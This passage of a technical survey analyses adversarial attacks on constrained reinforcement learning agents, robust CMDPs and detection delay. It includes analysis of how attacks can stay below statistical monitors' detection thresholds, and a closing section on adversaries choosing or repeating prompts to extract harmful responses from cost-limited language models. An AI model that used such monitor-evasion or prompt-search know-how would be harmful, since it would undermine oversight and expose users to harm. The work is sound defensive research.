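where $\bar D=(1-\gamma)\sum_k\gamma^k\delta_k$ is the average change per state. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) obtains the same factor by adding 1 for the changed actions and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ for the changed states.

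With $\gamma=0.99$, an average change of 1% already gives a bound of 1, which rules nothing out because total variation distance never exceeds 1. An average change this small can in fact have a large effect. An attacker who changes only the first action of every run has $\bar D=1-\gamma=0.01$, but that one action can send the agent to a part of the environment that it would never otherwise have visited.

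The bound is better if the attacker can change the action probabilities by at most $\delta$ in every state, as with a limited probability of control. The runs then stay together through step $t$ with probability at least $(1-\delta)^{t+1}$, and the same sum gives

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu,\mu')\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ the two bounds are as follows.

| Change in action probabilities | Bound if this is the average | Bound if no state exceeds it |
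|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.92 |

A cap in every state therefore protects the agent better than a cap on the average. But even with a cap of 1%, an attacker may be able to change how the agent spends half of its discounted time.

Liu and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind. For rewards between 0 and 1, the victim's total discounted reward changes by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. They conclude that an attacker needs a large budget to do significant damage, whereas tiny changes can have large effects on image classifiers. The bound supports this conclusion only for short horizons. At $\gamma=0.99$, the total reward can't exceed 100, and the bound reaches 100 when $\epsilon$ is only 0.5%. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

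If the defender knows the average KL divergence $\kappa$ between the action distributions with and without the attack, Pinsker's inequality gives $\bar D\le\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. The influence bound becomes

$$|J'_f-J_f|\le\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2}}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. With $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is informative only if $\kappa$ is below $2(1-\gamma)^2=0.0002$ nats. At $\kappa=0.01$ nats, the bound is about seven times the range of the signal.

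An attack can change an agent's actions a lot without doing harm, because different actions may have the same consequences. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives an example of two different policies that visit any given state equally often. A defender can therefore use the size of a policy change to put an upper limit on the damage, but not to estimate it.

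### Can a better policy resist the attack?

Russo and Proutiere study an attacker who replaces actions without the agent's knowledge. In their model, the reward depends on the action that the agent chose, so a replacement does harm only through the states that follow. For rewards between $-R^*$ and $R^*$, they prove that the agent's total discounted reward falls by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R^*}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a,\bar a}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s,\bar a)\big).$$

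The last factor measures how differently two actions in the same state can affect the next state. To prove the bound, let $\Delta$ be the largest loss from any starting state. The attack doesn't change the immediate reward. A replacement changes the probabilities of the next state, and the values of the possible next states differ by at most $2R^*/(1-\gamma)$. One replacement therefore causes a loss of at most $2\gamma R^*/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance. Later attacks add at most $\gamma\Delta$. $\Delta$ is at most the sum of these two losses, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

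If two actions in some state always lead to different next states, the distance is 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is then 99 times the largest possible loss.

This bound doesn't depend on the agent's policy, unlike earlier bounds for false observations. Russo and Proutiere take this as a sign that the damage depends mostly on the environment, so a robust policy may not always exist and detecting the attack may be the better defence.

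Their conclusion is right for an attacker who can replace any action with any other at every step, because that attacker controls where the system goes whatever the agent chooses. But an upper bound that doesn't depend on the policy doesn't show that all policies are equally vulnerable, and some policies may be robust against an attacker with a smaller budget.

In an example from McMahan and colleagues, an agent has 20 steps to cross a grid while avoiding lava, and the attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored regions. The agent's original path goes through one of these regions and earns 3 without an attack, but −160 when the attacker replaces the agent's actions. Another path passes between the two regions and also earns 3, which no attack can reduce. The defender has to know where the attacker can act, which in practice depends on good monitoring.

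Finding the best defence is harder than finding the best attack. McMahan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best defence is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations. They give polynomial-time methods for the case where the agent sees the true state, but the resulting policy may still perform badly against a very powerful attacker.

### How long detection takes

Statisticians call the detection of an attack that starts at an unknown time "quickest change detection". A monitor watches the system and raises an alarm when its behaviour appears to have changed. Let $T$ be the average number of steps until a false alarm when there is no attack, and let $I$ be the average KL divergence per step between what the monitor sees under attack and what it would normally expect. When $T$ is large, the expected delay in the worst case is at least about

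$$\frac{\ln T}{I}.$$

The best-known detector, CUSUM, shows where this formula comes from. At each step it calculates the logarithm of how much more likely the latest observation is under attack than in normal operation. It adds this to a running sum, resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold $c$. Without an attack, a sum that starts at zero reaches $c$ before its next reset with probability at most $e^{-c}$, so a threshold of $\ln T$ keeps false alarms about $T$ or more steps apart. Under attack, the sum grows by $I$ per step on average, so it reaches the threshold after about $\ln(T)/I$ steps.

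With $I=0.01$ nats per step and one false alarm per 10,000 steps, detection takes about $9.21/0.01\approx920$ steps. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases this to only about 1,380 steps. Halving $I$ doubles the delay.

Suppose the monitor sees which route the delivery robot takes but not which one it chose. The attack lowers the share of fast trips from 25% to 15%. An attacker with half the budget would lower it only to 20%. With $T=10{,}000$, the formula gives the following results.

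| Trips replaced | Reward lost per trip | Nats per trip | Trips until detection | Reward lost before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.030 | 309 | 186 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.007 | 1,315 | 395 |

The weaker attack does about twice as much damage before detection. Halving the attack halves the damage per trip but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter, so detection takes about four times as long. Statistical detection alone is therefore a poor defence against small, persistent interference. A monitor that could compare each trip with the robot's own log of its choices would do much better, because it would detect the attack on the first replaced trip.

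The formula becomes accurate only as $T$ goes to infinity. If the attacker replaced 1% of trips, the formula would give a delay of about 34,000 trips, which can't be right for $T=10{,}000$ because a false alarm would normally occur sooner. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey, credits the statistician Lorden with showing that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become rarer. But using CUSUM requires knowing how the system behaves under attack, which a defender usually doesn't know.

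The constant also depends on the definition of good detection. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) limits the probabilities of false alarms and late detections over a fixed period. Its bound replaces the KL divergence with a larger quantity, the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio under attack. For the robot with 10% of trips replaced, this quantity is 0.052, while the KL divergence is 0.030.

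### Detectability as a cost limit

Russo and Proutiere use $I$ as the attacker's budget. An attack that keeps $I$ at or below $\varepsilon$ delays detection by at least about $\ln(T)/\varepsilon$. The attacker's problem is not yet a CMDP, because the monitor observes only the mixture of outcomes that the attack produces. The KL divergence in each state depends on all of the attacker's action probabilities in that state, so no cost function fixed in advance can express it.

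They therefore charge the attacker separately for each replacement:

$$c(s,a,\bar a)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,\bar a)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

The expected discounted cost must not exceed $\varepsilon$. This is a CMDP in the standard form of Altman's book, so a linear program can solve it and the best attack may have to be randomized. When the discount factor is close to 1, the expected cost is at least the true detectability, because a mixture is at least as hard to detect as its parts are on average.

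The approximation can be poor. Suppose the agent's chosen action leads to a good state with probability 0.9 and the replacement does so with probability 0.5. Each replacement contributes 0.51 nats, so replacing 10% of actions adds up to 0.051 nats per step. But the share of good states the monitor observes falls only from 0.9 to 0.86, a divergence of 0.008 nats per step. With $T=10{,}000$, detection would take about 1,150 steps instead of the 180 that the approximation gives.

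This error is harmless for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but it misleads a defender who wants a bound on damage. The CMDP excludes some attacks that meet the true limit on detectability, so it may underestimate the worst damage. Another linear program in the paper finds the least detectable attack that lowers the agent's average reward to a given level. Russo and Proutiere suggest using it to compare policies, but it can also mislead a defender because it may overestimate how easy attacks are to detect.

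In a simulated inventory with uncertain demand, the attack with a limit on KL divergence took about three times as long to detect as an attack that limited only the size of each change, and it lowered the reward by a similar amount. When a fixed penalty on KL divergence replaced the limit, the attack's detectability was about 0.56 for penalties below roughly 12 and zero for penalties above that. As with the delivery robot's penalty, no setting gave a value in between.

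### Attacks on what the agent learns

The attacks described so far target a trained agent, but Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, consider an attacker who misleads the agent during training about which of several environments it is in. Choosing at random which environment to show destroys information, so the agent can't always tell which one it is in, even if it knows the attacker's probabilities. If the attacker always swapped the environments in the same way, an agent that knew the rule could reverse it. The budget $B$ limits the attack's expected cost.

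The amount of damage depends on how much the agent can still learn. Let $P_e$ be the probability that the agent's best guess about the environment is wrong, and suppose that each environment has a different best policy and that any other policy loses more than $\epsilon$ there. The agent's regret, which is the value it loses compared with knowing the environment, is then at least $\epsilon P_e$. Fano's inequality from information theory gives a lower bound on $P_e$. If $X$ is the true environment, $Y$ is what the agent sees and there are $n$ possible environments, then

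$$H(P_e)+P_e\log n\ \ge\ H(X)-I(X;Y),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty and the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much $Y$ reveals about $X$. For two equally likely environments and an observation that reveals nothing, the true error probability is 0.5, but this version of the inequality guarantees only about 0.23.

The paper calculates regret against budget for a toy problem with three states, three actions and two equally likely environments. Making the first environment look like the second has a cost of 1.5, and the reverse has a cost of 2. Regret rises with the budget until $B=0.711$, where it reaches its maximum of 44.3% of the unattacked value. An attack that minimises mutual information reaches the same maximum at $B=0.7285$. Removing all the information would require a budget of at least 0.75. Regret peaks slightly below that, probably because the agent's best policy no longer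 depends on what it observes.

"Invincible" is too strong a word for these attacks outside the paper's setting, in which the agent chooses its policy after training on false data and does not revise it. An agent that could collect even a little reliable data, or keep learning after deployment, might discover which environment it was in. Still, the theorem shows that knowing the attacker's strategy is not enough to undo the attack.

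Training against attacks can also reduce the damage. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tests agents on bandit problems (decision problems with a single state) while an attacker falsifies the rewards. A larger attack budget increased the regret of the standard methods. Agents trained against an attacker with a budget of 1 were also more robust against budgets of 3 and 5. The paper leaves attacks on observations and actions to future work.

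## Does a cost limit still hold when the agent is under attack?

A designer who calculates that a policy meets its cost limit assumes that the agent's observations are correct and that its actions are carried out unchanged. An attacker can make either assumption false. The delivery robot's best policy takes the fast route across the yard on 25% of trips, which uses up its cost limit of 0.25 and earns a reward of 5.5 per trip. Suppose an attacker switches 10% of all trips from the slow route to the fast one. The robot then takes the fast route on 35% of trips, which raises its expected cost to 0.35. Its reward also rises, to 6.1, so an operator who watches only for falling reward would miss the attack.

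The designer can prepare for this attack by training the robot with a limit of 0.15. The attack then raises the cost only to 0.25, but the robot earns just 4.9 per trip when there is no attack. The right margin also depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose the attacker can instead convert 2 out of every 15 slow trips, which is still 10% of all trips for the original robot. The robot trained at 0.15 makes more slow trips, so the attacker converts more of them and the cost reaches 0.263. The training limit would have to be about 0.135 to keep the cost at 0.25. If the attacker can convert more than 25% of all trips, no margin is enough, because even a robot that always goes slow would exceed the limit.

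In larger environments, the designer can subtract from the cost limit the largest cost increase that the attacker's budget allows. General bounds on that increase quickly use up the limit as the attacker's budget grows. With costs between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound reaches 0.25 for an attacker who can change the action probabilities in each state by only 0.33%.

### Why the best policy has no margin

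The robot's lack of a margin is typical. Whenever a limit reduces the best achievable reward, the best policy that meets the limit has an expected cost equal to it. If its expected cost were lower, the agent could randomly choose at the start of each run between that policy and one that breaks the limit but earns more reward. With a small enough probability of choosing the unsafe policy, the mixture would still meet the limit and earn more on average, so the original policy could not have been the best.

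*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy within the cost limit. The paper proves that every tempting policy breaks the limit, since otherwise it would be the best policy within the limit. An agent under attack behaves like some other policy, so an attacker who raises an optimal agent's reward must also push its cost above the limit.

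The optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ gives the smallest possible violation. If the best constrained reward is $V(d)$, and the attacked agent has reward $J'_r$ and cost $J'_c$, the inequality behind the zero duality gap implies

$$J'_c-d\ \ge\ \frac{J'_r-V(d)}{\lambda^*}.$$

For the robot, a reward gain of 0.6 divided by a multiplier of 6 gives a violation of at least 0.1, which is the violation the attack causes. An unexpected rise in reward is therefore a warning that the agent may be violating its cost limit. The formula applies only to optimal agents, since a poorly trained agent can increase its reward without breaking its limit.

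### Attacks on what the agent observes

Liu and colleagues tested agents against an attacker who can falsify their observations within a small distance of the true state. One attack chooses observations that lead the agent to take actions with a high expected cost, and the other chooses observations that lead it to actions with a high expected reward, which the agent was trained to seek.

A simulated car, drone and ant each learned two tasks. In Run, the agent earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for moving around a circle that lies partly outside the safe region. The agents learned with a PID multiplier and, without an attack, had average costs below 5 per episode.

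In the table, "attacked" means the higher of the average costs under the two attacks. The last two columns describe agents trained against the reward-maximising attack. "Reward kept" compares their reward without an attack to the original agents' reward.

| Task | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | Retrained, attacked | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 184.1 | 0.04 | 89% |
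| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 79.0 | 6.6 | 65% |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 120.7 | 1.6 | 85% |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 89.2 | 2.2 | 61% |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 24.1 | 6.8 | 51% |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 80.6 | 5.7 | 66% |

The reward-maximising attack kept or raised the original agents' reward on four of the six tasks. On Car-Run, reward rose from 561 to 625 while cost rose from almost zero to 184. But on Drone-Circle, reward fell from 707 to 122, which an operator would notice. An exact reward-maximising attack could never do worse than leaving the observations unchanged, so the implemented attack was only an approximation. The cost-maximising attack was imperfect too, since the reward-maximising attack caused nearly twice as much cost on Ant-Run.

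An older attack, which changes the agent's actions as much as possible, was effective at reducing reward but often ineffective at raising cost. On the Car-Circle task, it led to a lower cost than random noise did. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent that performs badly may also stay away from dangerous areas. Tests that measure only lost reward can therefore miss attacks on safety.

Defences designed to protect reward had the same weakness. One defence, which trains the agent to act similarly on true and false observations, preserved reward well on Ant-Run, but the agent's cost still reached 122.7 under attack. Training with random noise barely helped on Car-Run, where the cost remained about 184.

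Adversarial training worked much better. The agent collects its training data while under attack, and the algorithm updates the policy and multiplier using the resulting costs. Liu and colleagues strengthen the attack gradually, because a strong attack at the start can stop the agent from exploring. They acknowledge that the method takes substantial resources in real environments and may be unstable on more complex tasks.

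In theory, an agent that meets its cost limit under the worst cost-maximising attack meets it under every attack of the same size. In practice, training used an approximation of that attack, and the guarantee didn't hold. On Drone-Run, the agent trained against the cost-maximising attack had an average cost of 3.0 under that attack but 13.5 under the reward-maximising one. An agent with a low cost under known attacks could still have a higher cost under a better one.

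### When the environment differs from the model

An attacker can also change what happens after the agent acts, for example by making a floor slippery. Ordinary modelling errors have the same effect, and researchers studied them first. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and Singular Perturbations in Constrained Markov Decision Problems*, examined when small changes in a CMDP leave its solution nearly unchanged.

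A small change in cost can greatly reduce the best reward when Slater's condition fails. Suppose the delivery robot can also stay in its depot for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the slow route has a cost of 0.001 instead of 0. With a limit of 0.25, the best reward falls only from 5.5 to about 5.496. With a limit of 0, Slater's condition fails, and the best reward drops from 4 to 0 because the robot may no longer leave its depot.

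The robot's original policy now has an expected cost of 0.25075, which exceeds the limit of 0.25, so it is no longer feasible even though the best reward is nearly unchanged. Avoiding even this tiny violation requires a margin below the limit.

Long-run averages can also be unstable when a model omits a rare transition. Suppose that at every step, the system has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a dangerous state that it can never leave. A model that omits this transition predicts no time in the dangerous state, while the true long-run share is 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the same omission understates the discounted share by only about 0.0001. A perturbation that changes which states the system can reach or leave is called singular.

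### Limits that hold for a whole set of models

A robust CMDP is a CMDP whose limits must hold for every transition model $P$ in a stated set $\mathcal P$:

$$\text{maximise}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,P)\le d.$$

The set of possible transition probabilities can describe an attacker's abilities or the designer's uncertainty. Most research assumes that this set is rectangular, which means that the worst transition probabilities can be chosen separately for each state-action pair. This makes the worst-case cost of a given policy easier to calculate, but it can lead to overly cautious policies because it allows the worst case to occur at every state-action pair at once.

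Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, proposed this combination of robust and constrained MDPs for agents that train in a simulator and then work in the real world. They build the set from data. If the dataset contains $n$ transitions from a state-action pair, the true probabilities may differ from the estimates by a total of at most

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}},$$

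where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. With 10 states, 2 actions, $\delta=0.1$ and 100 transitions per pair, $\psi$ is about 0.49. The probability of an event such as entering a dangerous state could then be up to 25 percentage points higher than estimated. With 10,000 transitions per pair, the figure is 2.5 points.

Russel and colleagues used a primal-dual method with a single worst-case model for both reward and cost. Their test on an inventory problem reported the distribution of returns, so it doesn't show whether the agents met their limit. In *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens (2023) instead chose the model that is worst for reward and cost combined, with cost weighted by the current multiplier. In a second version of the algorithm, an adversary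 learns this model gradually.

### Why a duality gap can appear

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that in a robust MDP without cost limits, if the uncertainty set is rectangular, the adversary can solve a separate problem for each state-action pair, so the outcome is the same whether the agent or the adversary chooses first. This duality between agent and adversary is different from the duality between a constrained problem and its multipliers.

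With a cost limit, the environment that is worst for reward may differ from the one that is worst for cost. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues point out in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) that the Lagrangian then adds up values from different environments. No single occupation measure describes both, so the usual proof of zero duality gap fails.

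A failed proof doesn't mean that there is a gap, but Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, construct an example with one. It can describe a machine that is either working or in maintenance. While working, it may request maintenance, and each request succeeds with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. After one step of maintenance it returns to work. The machine earns 1 for each working step but must spend at least a given share of its time in maintenance. (As a CMDP, every working step has a cost of 1.)

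For the reward, the worst case is that requests succeed 75% of the time. For the maintenance requirement, it is 25%. Let $x$ be the probability of a request at each working step. With $\gamma=0.5$, the worst-case shares are

$$\text{working}=\frac{1}{1+0.375x},\qquad\text{maintenance}=\frac{0.125x}{1+0.125x}.$$

If the requirement is 10%, the machine must request maintenance with probability $8/9$, and its worst-case reward is 0.75. The dual bound is smallest at a multiplier of $27/11\approx2.45$, which acts as a bonus for each step of maintenance.

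| Probability of request | Worst-case reward | Worst-case maintenance | Reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8/9 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.111 | 1 |

In an ordinary CMDP, no policy has a better Lagrangian value than the best constrained policy at the optimal multiplier. Here both "never" and "always" have strictly better values, so a primal-dual method would tend to switch between those two. The dual bound is 0.7545, which leaves a duality gap of 0.0045.

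Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of 21/22, but their calculation uses a requirement that no policy can meet. In their units the requirement is 1, while the largest achievable value is 2/9. Their theorem is still correct, because a gap does exist when the requirement is smaller. The gap can also be larger with other numbers. For example, if requests succeed with probability between 10% and 100%, $\gamma=0.99$ and the requirement is 4.5%, the best reward is about 0.68 and the dual bound is 0.75.

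Drawing a policy at the start of each run closes the gap. In the original example, the machine would always request maintenance in 90% of runs and never in the other 10%. This mixture has a worst-case maintenance share of 10% and a worst-case reward of 0.7545. In an ordinary CMDP, some policy that randomises at every step would have the same occupation measure as the mixture. Here, the request probability that reproduces the mixture is 0.889 if requests succeed 25% of the time but 0.867 if they succeed 75% of the time, so no single such policy matches it in both environments.

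According to Ma and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this kind of mixture to restore strong duality. The mixture has the same drawback as having the delivery robot choose one route for a whole run, because the machine would never get maintenance in a tenth of the runs.

### What replaces the primal-dual method

Finding the best policy at a fixed multiplier can be hard even with no duality gap. Kitamura and colleagues give an example with two possible environments, where changing an action improves the objective in one but increases the constraint cost in the other. The gradients of the objective and the constraint cost can cancel at a bad policy, so gradient-based training gets stuck there.

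Several newer algorithms therefore avoid adding reward and cost together. Ma and colleagues' method, RRPO, checks the worst-case cost of the current policy. If a cost exceeds its limit by more than a set tolerance, the next update reduces that cost. Otherwise the algorithm tries to improve the reward, and it records the best acceptable policy so far.

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, state the objective as a loss to minimise. Let $J_0$ be its worst-case value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $J_c$ be the worst-case cost. They solve

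$$\text{minimise}\quad\max\left\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{w},\ J_c(\pi)-d\right\}$$

for a large number $w$. At the best constrained policy, the second term is at most 0 and the first is at most $1/w$. The minimum is therefore at most $1/w$, so the policy that achieves it exceeds the limit by no more than that. With $w=100$, the violation is at most 0.01. This policy's loss is also no greater than that of the best constrained policy.

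RRPO's theorem allows both the lost reward and the constraint violation to include a term proportional to the size of the uncertainty set, and longer training doesn't remove it. An earlier version of the paper omitted this term, and the mistake was found in open peer review. Kitamura and colleagues claimed a near-optimality guarantee for their own algorithm, which searches for the best achievable reward, but that result is incorrect according to an erratum.

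The erratum relies on *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, which proves that finding an approximately optimal policy for a robust CMDP can be NP-hard even when the transition set is rectangular. The paper also gives an example with no cost limit and only two possible models, in which gradient descent gets stuck at a policy with a worst-case total cost of 0.505, while another policy has 0.1.

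This result raises doubts about Ganguly and colleagues' guarantees. Their strongest one assumes that the best policy stays below the limit by a known margin. Nearby policies then meet the limit too, so the best policy is at least a local optimum of the problem without the limit. For rectangular sets and starting distributions that cover every state, such a local optimum is also global, so the assumption holds only when the limit doesn't reduce the reward. A weaker guarantee drops this assumption and allows a small violation, but it appears to imply that an NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time.

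The algorithms can still be useful in practice. Ma and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid with a short, risky path and a longer, safer one. When the floor might be slippery, RRPO chose the safer path, while a method that ignored the uncertainty chose the short one. In Mountain Car, where a car must climb a hill without going too fast, RRPO had much lower costs when gravity increased from 0.0025 to 0.003. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, RRPO also earned more reward than a robust primal-dual method. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that primal-dual methods can still find good policies in particular cases despite the duality gap.

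### Opponents with goals of their own

A robust CMDP evaluates each policy under the worst-case environment. In a constrained Markov game, several agents each have their own rewards and cost limits. At an equilibrium, no agent can increase its reward by changing its policy alone while staying within its cost limits.

An agent that meets its cost limit at an equilibrium can exceed it when another agent's behavior changes. Suppose two robots share a yard, and robot A has a cost of 1 whenever both are there, with a limit of 0.1 on its expected cost. Robot B has only enough fuel to cross on 20% of trips. If they choose independently, robot A can cross on half of its trips, because $0.5\times0.2=0.1$. If someone gives robot B enough fuel to cross every time, robot A's expected cost rises to 0.5. To stay within its limit whatever robot B does, robot A could cross on only 10% of trips.

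An adversary may instead control the agent's objective. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) let an adversary choose a new loss function for every episode, while costs still come from a fixed distribution. If the learner knows a policy that meets every limit with a margin, it can stay within the limits in every episode with high probability, and it can learn to do nearly as well as the best fixed policy. If such a policy exists but the learner doesn't know it, the total violation stays below a bound that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. These guarantees don't cover an adversary who can change which actions are dangerous.

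### Prompts that an adversary chooses

A language model's cost limit applies to the average over its training prompts, but an attacker chooses which prompts to send. Suppose harmful responses have a cost of 1, all others have a cost of 0, and the limit is 1%. If one kind of request makes up 0.1% of the training prompts, the model could respond harmfully to all of them and still meet the limit. A user who sends only such requests would then get a harmful response every time.

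The limit gives some protection if the adversary's prompts resemble the training data. If no prompt is more than $k$ times as likely under attack as in training, and costs are never negative, a policy that meets the limit $d$ in training has an expected cost of at most $kd$ under attack. The same calculation applies to quantilizers. With a limit of 1%, the bound reaches 100% at $k=100$ and is useless. If the attack uses prompts that never occur in training, there is no bound. The bound also fails if costs can be negative, because safe responses to ordinary prompts may have offset harmful ones in training.

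Repeated attempts also weaken the limit. If a prompt produces a harmful response with probability 1%, an adversary who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response, assuming the responses are independent. Even a limit that held separately for every prompt would allow this.

The experiments on models trained with cost limits provide only indirect evidence about such adversaries. Safe RLHF produced far fewer harmful responses to evaluation prompts than the original model, and RAD did better than Safe RLHF on HarmBench's unfamiliar requests. Both results suggest that training with cost constraints can reduce harm beyond the training prompts. But they are averages over prompts researchers selected, and an adversary can keep looking for the prompts on which a particular model does worst.

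Safe RLHF's later rounds partly addressed this by adding prompts that had produced harmful answers. Like adversarial training for robots, adding these prompts makes the limit apply to attacks the developers have already found. The average cost may still leave out new kinds of attack, and a cost model that misjudges them would not help the language model learn to refuse.
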